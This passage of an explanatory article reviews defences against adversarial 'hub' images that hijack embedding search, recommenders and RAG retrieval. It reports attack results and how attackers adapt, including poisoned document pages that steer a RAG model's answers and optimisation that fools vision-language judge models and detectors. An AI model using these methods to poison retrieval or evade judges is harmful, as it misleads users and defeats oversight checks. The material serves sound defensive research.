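Natural hubs spoil ordinary search too, so researchers already had methods for suppressing them. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, Querybank Normalisation, on their adversarial hubs. The operator collects a bank of typical queries and searches the gallery with each of them in advance. Every image that comes up near the top for at least one bank query goes on a watch list. For each image c, the engine also stores p_1 to p_K, its similarities to the K bank queries closest to it. When the first result for a user's query q is on the watch list, the engine replaces the raw similarity s(q, c) with

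exp( β · s(q, c) ) / Σ_k exp( β · p_k )

where β sets the strength of the correction.

Taking the logarithm keeps the order of the results. It gives β · s(q, c) minus a term that, for large β, is close to β times the image's highest similarity to any bank query. The engine therefore ranks images roughly by how much closer they are to this query than to their closest bank query. A general hub is close to the whole bank, so it is rarely closer to this query than to its closest bank query.

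The table gives the results on ImageBind, with captions as queries.

| Hub and queries | Top-1, uncorrected | Top-1, corrected | Top-10, uncorrected | Top-10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hub, all captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word hub, target captions | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster hub, target captions | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Cluster hub, unrelated captions | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

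The correction improved search accuracy. With no adversarial hub in the gallery, it raised the share of captions for which the right photograph ranked first from 48.4% to 49.9%, because it also suppresses natural hubs. With a general hub present, it raised the share from 10.9% to 49.7%.

The general hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, probably because the engine applies the correction only when the photograph in first place is on the watch list. Otherwise, the hub keeps its rank. Before the correction, it ranked between second and tenth for 13.9% of captions. An attacker who is content with second place might be able to exploit this rule.

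Hubs for one topic survive the correction because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the captions they target differ from the general queries in the bank. Such a hub is much closer to its target captions than to anything in the bank, so it keeps a large lead. The correction even makes a cluster hub harder to notice. The hub lost nearly all the first places it had held for unrelated captions, and its median rank for those captions went from 24 to about 4,000. It stayed in first place for the captions the attacker wanted.

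A bank drawn from a shop's own search log would contain many toaster queries, so a hub aimed at toasters would lose some of its ranking advantage. This is an inference. Such a bank would help least with rare searches, and Zhang and colleagues expect a representative bank to need millions or even billions of queries.

### Keeping the correction up to date

These results come from a version that recalculates the watch list and the stored similarities whenever the gallery changes. Zhang and colleagues think this takes too much computation for a large system. If an operator recalculates only once a night, a hub added in the morning isn't on the watch list, and its rank stays uncorrected until that night.

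A full recalculation may be unnecessary, though. An image's stored similarities depend only on that image and the bank, so a new upload leaves the other images' similarities unchanged. The engine would only need to compare the new vector with the bank. For a million bank queries and vectors of 1,024 numbers, that takes about a billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second. The operator could also keep new images out of the results until the next recalculation. The published test didn't include either option, but both follow from how the method works.

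A variant that uses only the bank queries nearest to the gallery's images is more than 100 times faster, but with it the general hub ranked first for 3.3% of captions and reached the top ten for 45.2%.

Zhang and colleagues made all these hubs without accounting for the correction, and they expect an attacker who accounts for it to achieve more. In the simplest adaptation, which needs no new method, the attacker can replace the one general hub with several cluster hubs, each of which survives the correction on its own topic.

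### Cleaning the image before the model reads it

A faint perturbation might not survive the resizing and compression that many sites already apply to uploads. Zhang and colleagues tried common transformations: JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips, and random shifts of position and perspective. With these applied, the share of captions for which the right photograph ranked first fell by an average of 14.1% across their models.

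The attacker can adapt by applying the same transformations while running PGD, so that the perturbation is optimized to work despite them. A hub made this way ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind. That is far below 85.1%, but it is still about 6,150 captions, or 60 times as many as the most frequent natural hub.

The published figures are for all the transformations combined. JPEG compression alone would probably harm search less than a set that includes flips and changes of perspective, but it might also remove less of the perturbation. Shereen and colleagues say they have not yet tested their altered document pages under compression.

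A trained filter may do less harm to the image. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, put one in front of a recommender that uses product photos. They train a network on pairs of clean and perturbed photos to recover the clean one. The loss compares the network's output with the clean photo both pixel by pixel and inside a standard image network, because a perturbation too faint to see can grow as it passes through the layers. A second network compares each upload with its filtered version and flags the upload if they differ too much. The filter is easy to add because the recommender doesn't have to change.

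The perturbations used to train the filter come from gradients through the recommender alone. An attacker who knew about the filter could compute gradients through it too, as Zhang and colleagues did with the simpler transformations.

### Training a model that is harder to move

Zhou and colleagues designed two kinds of adversarial training for ranking models. The first trains on images perturbed to move their vectors as far as possible. The second perturbs a matching and a non-matching image until their vectors nearly coincide, then trains the model to separate them. With a budget of 8/255 and one target query, the average promoted product photo ranked 0.1% of the way down the list on an ordinary model, 12.5% with the first defence and 24.1% with the second. In a gallery of 60,000, those are places 60, 7,500 and 14,460. The attacker had the defended model's parameters, so the attack was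 already somewhat adapted to the defence, though PGD took only 32 steps. Both defences made ordinary search much worse. In the 2020 experiments, the first cut the share of product queries whose top result was a correct match from 63.1% to 46.4%, and the second reached only 47.5% a year later.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that adversarial training suits large search models. A search model has to distinguish images that differ only slightly, and that sensitivity also lets a perturbation move an image's vector. They also point out that most evidence for adversarial training comes from small test datasets. Yang and Zhou used four adversarially trained versions of CLIP as surrogates, but their experiments don't show how well these models resist a hub.

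The operator of a recommender can leave the image network alone and retrain only the part that matches products to users, which takes less computation. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) do this in *Band Together* for systems that use both a photo and a description. During training, they perturb the vectors of both, and they treat every product as a possible target because the operator can't know which one a seller will promote. They also push the two perturbations to work in the same direction, since the photo and the description otherwise tend to appeal to different users and partly cancel out. This gives the system a stronger attack to train against.

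The table shows how often unpopular products reached a user's top 50 before and after a PGD attack. VBPR and MMGCN are recommenders. The last column is the relative fall in recall, a measure of how well the system recommends when nobody attacks it.

| Recommender and Amazon data | Ordinary training | Robust training | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby products | 0.667% → 4.143% | 0.621% → 1.544% | 5% |
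| VBPR, sports | 0.025% → 7.279% | 0.024% → 0.026% | 13% |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.036% → 1.438% | 0.030% → 0.038% | 13% |
| MMGCN, baby products | 0.622% → 3.421% | 0.479% → 0.520% | 17% |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.024% → 0.581% | 0.034% → 0.041% | 18% |
| MMGCN, clothing | 0.014% → 9.134% | 0.015% → 0.032% | 8% |

In five of the six cases, the defence almost eliminated the promotion. On MMGCN's clothing data, the average promoted product would have reached about 3,600 of 39,387 users without the defence and 13 with it.

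The attack, however, changes the vectors directly instead of the pixels, and by at most 10% of their length, which turns them by less than six degrees. The general hub's pixel changes turned its vector by at least 58 degrees. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a seller who perturbs a photo could probably move its vector much farther than this defence was trained to withstand. Xian and colleagues also found that allowing larger changes during training gave more protection.

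### Detecting altered images

An operator can leave the model as it is and reject suspicious images. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, built such a detector for engines that reduce each image to a short binary code. It combines three signs of tampering:

- The closest stored images are unusually far away.
- The network's outputs are almost exactly −1 or +1 before the engine rounds them, because PGD has pushed them towards a target code.
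- Blurring the image changes its code more than it would for an ordinary image.

With thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images, the detector missed between 0.3% and 1.3% of targeted attacks on four image collections. When an attacker knew all three tests and built images to pass them, the detection rate fell to about 40% in the attacker's best case, but only about 45% of those attempts produced a working image. If the 40% applies to the working images, roughly 27% of attempts both worked and escaped detection. That would be enough for a seller with a few dozen listings, especially one who could run the detector privately and upload only the images that passed.

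Xiao and colleagues run the detector on queries, and it would be less useful on uploads. The first test would help little, because a promoted image is supposed to lie close to images of the target category. The second test, which contributed most against targeted attacks, has no equivalent in an engine that ranks by full vectors without rounding them. Only the blur test remains, and on its own it missed between 2% and 27% of targeted attacks, depending on the collection.

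False alarms are also a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 photos a day and ten of them are perturbed. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary photos would send about 5,000 of them to the moderators along with the ten perturbed ones. A flag could still be a reason to look more closely at a photo, but hardly grounds for rejecting it.

### Checking what the search returns

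In a RAG system, the operator can also add defences between the search and the answer. Shereen and colleagues tested three of these against their white-box attacks on document search.

The first defence is to give the language model five pages instead of one, so that unaltered pages reduce the altered one's influence. This also helps ordinary users, since ColPali ranks the right page in the top five for 98% of questions and first for 67%. Shereen and colleagues scored how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's, with 1 meaning identical wording. On CLIP-L, a page designed to mislead a model that reads only that page scored 1.00 when read alone and −0.05 when the model read five pages. When the attacker optimised the page alongside other pages from the same source, the five-page score rose to 0.57. On ColPali and GME, even a page optimised this way scored about zero.

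The second defence has another vision-language model judge whether the retrieved page and the answer suit the question. Two of the three judges, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, gave the altered pages and their answers average scores of 0.03 or less out of 1. Once the attacker added the judge to the optimisation, the averages rose to between 0.79 and 1.00. Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't make the system more robust.

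That seems too pessimistic. When the attacker optimised against the other judges instead, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 still gave average relevance scores of at most 0.03. A judge whose weights the attacker can't obtain might therefore resist the attack, but the operator would need to know how many honest answers it rejects. The third judge, SmolVLM, was a poor choice even without adaptation, since it gave the altered pages an average relevance score of 0.63 in the single-query attack.

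Rewording the user's question was the weakest of the three defenses. A language model paraphrased every query, and the altered pages ranked first about as often as before. The one clear exception was a single-query attack on ColPali, where the rate fell from 60% (three of five starting pages) to 20% (one of five). ColPali compares individual words with parts of the page, so it may be more sensitive to changes in wording.

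Shereen and colleagues also suggest that voting could expose a single altered page. The model would answer from each page separately and keep the most common answer. Voting suits galleries where many items repeat the same fact, but in the study's main gallery only one page answers each question, so a vote among five pages could reject the right answer along with the wrong one.

### Defences suggested by the transfer results

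The largest drop in promotion in these experiments came from changing the weights. This suggests several measures, though the evidence for them is indirect.

One option is to avoid running a popular public model unchanged. An encoder from an uncommon family offers some protection, but only until the attacker identifies and downloads it. It may also search badly, as AudioCLIP does. Fine-tuning a strong public model on the shop's own photos looks better, because it produces private weights and could improve search. The operator should then also keep the vectors and similarity scores private, since an attacker who can obtain them doesn't need an attack that transfers from another model.

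The operator could also re-rank the results with a second encoder. The engine would retrieve the top 100 images with one model, then re-sort them by their similarity to the query under another. Judging by the failed transfers, a hub made for the first model would usually drop towards the bottom of the 100. The second model scores only 100 images per query, so the extra computation is modest.

An attacker who knew both encoders could optimise for both, though the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Optimising for several encoders at once weakened the general hub only slightly on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, but it weakened the altered document pages more on ColPali and GME. The second encoder would be most useful if its weights were private.

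A reviewer could check which searches a new photo would appear in, since inspecting the photo by eye won't reveal a perturbation of 8/255, which left Shereen and colleagues' pages almost indistinguishable from the originals. The engine can find these searches with the same query bank comparison that the score correction uses. If a kettle listing ranks high for dozens of toaster queries and few kettle queries, something is wrong, even though the number of matches is normal. This check might catch the topic hubs that Querybank Normalisation misses, provided the bank covers the topic.

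To get past the check, the seller would have to list the kettle as a toaster, and a moderator can see from the photo that this is false. The check would do nothing against pictures such as the edited Rembrandt, which rank high because of what they visibly show. The operator has to determine whether those pictures are genuine by some means other than their vectors.
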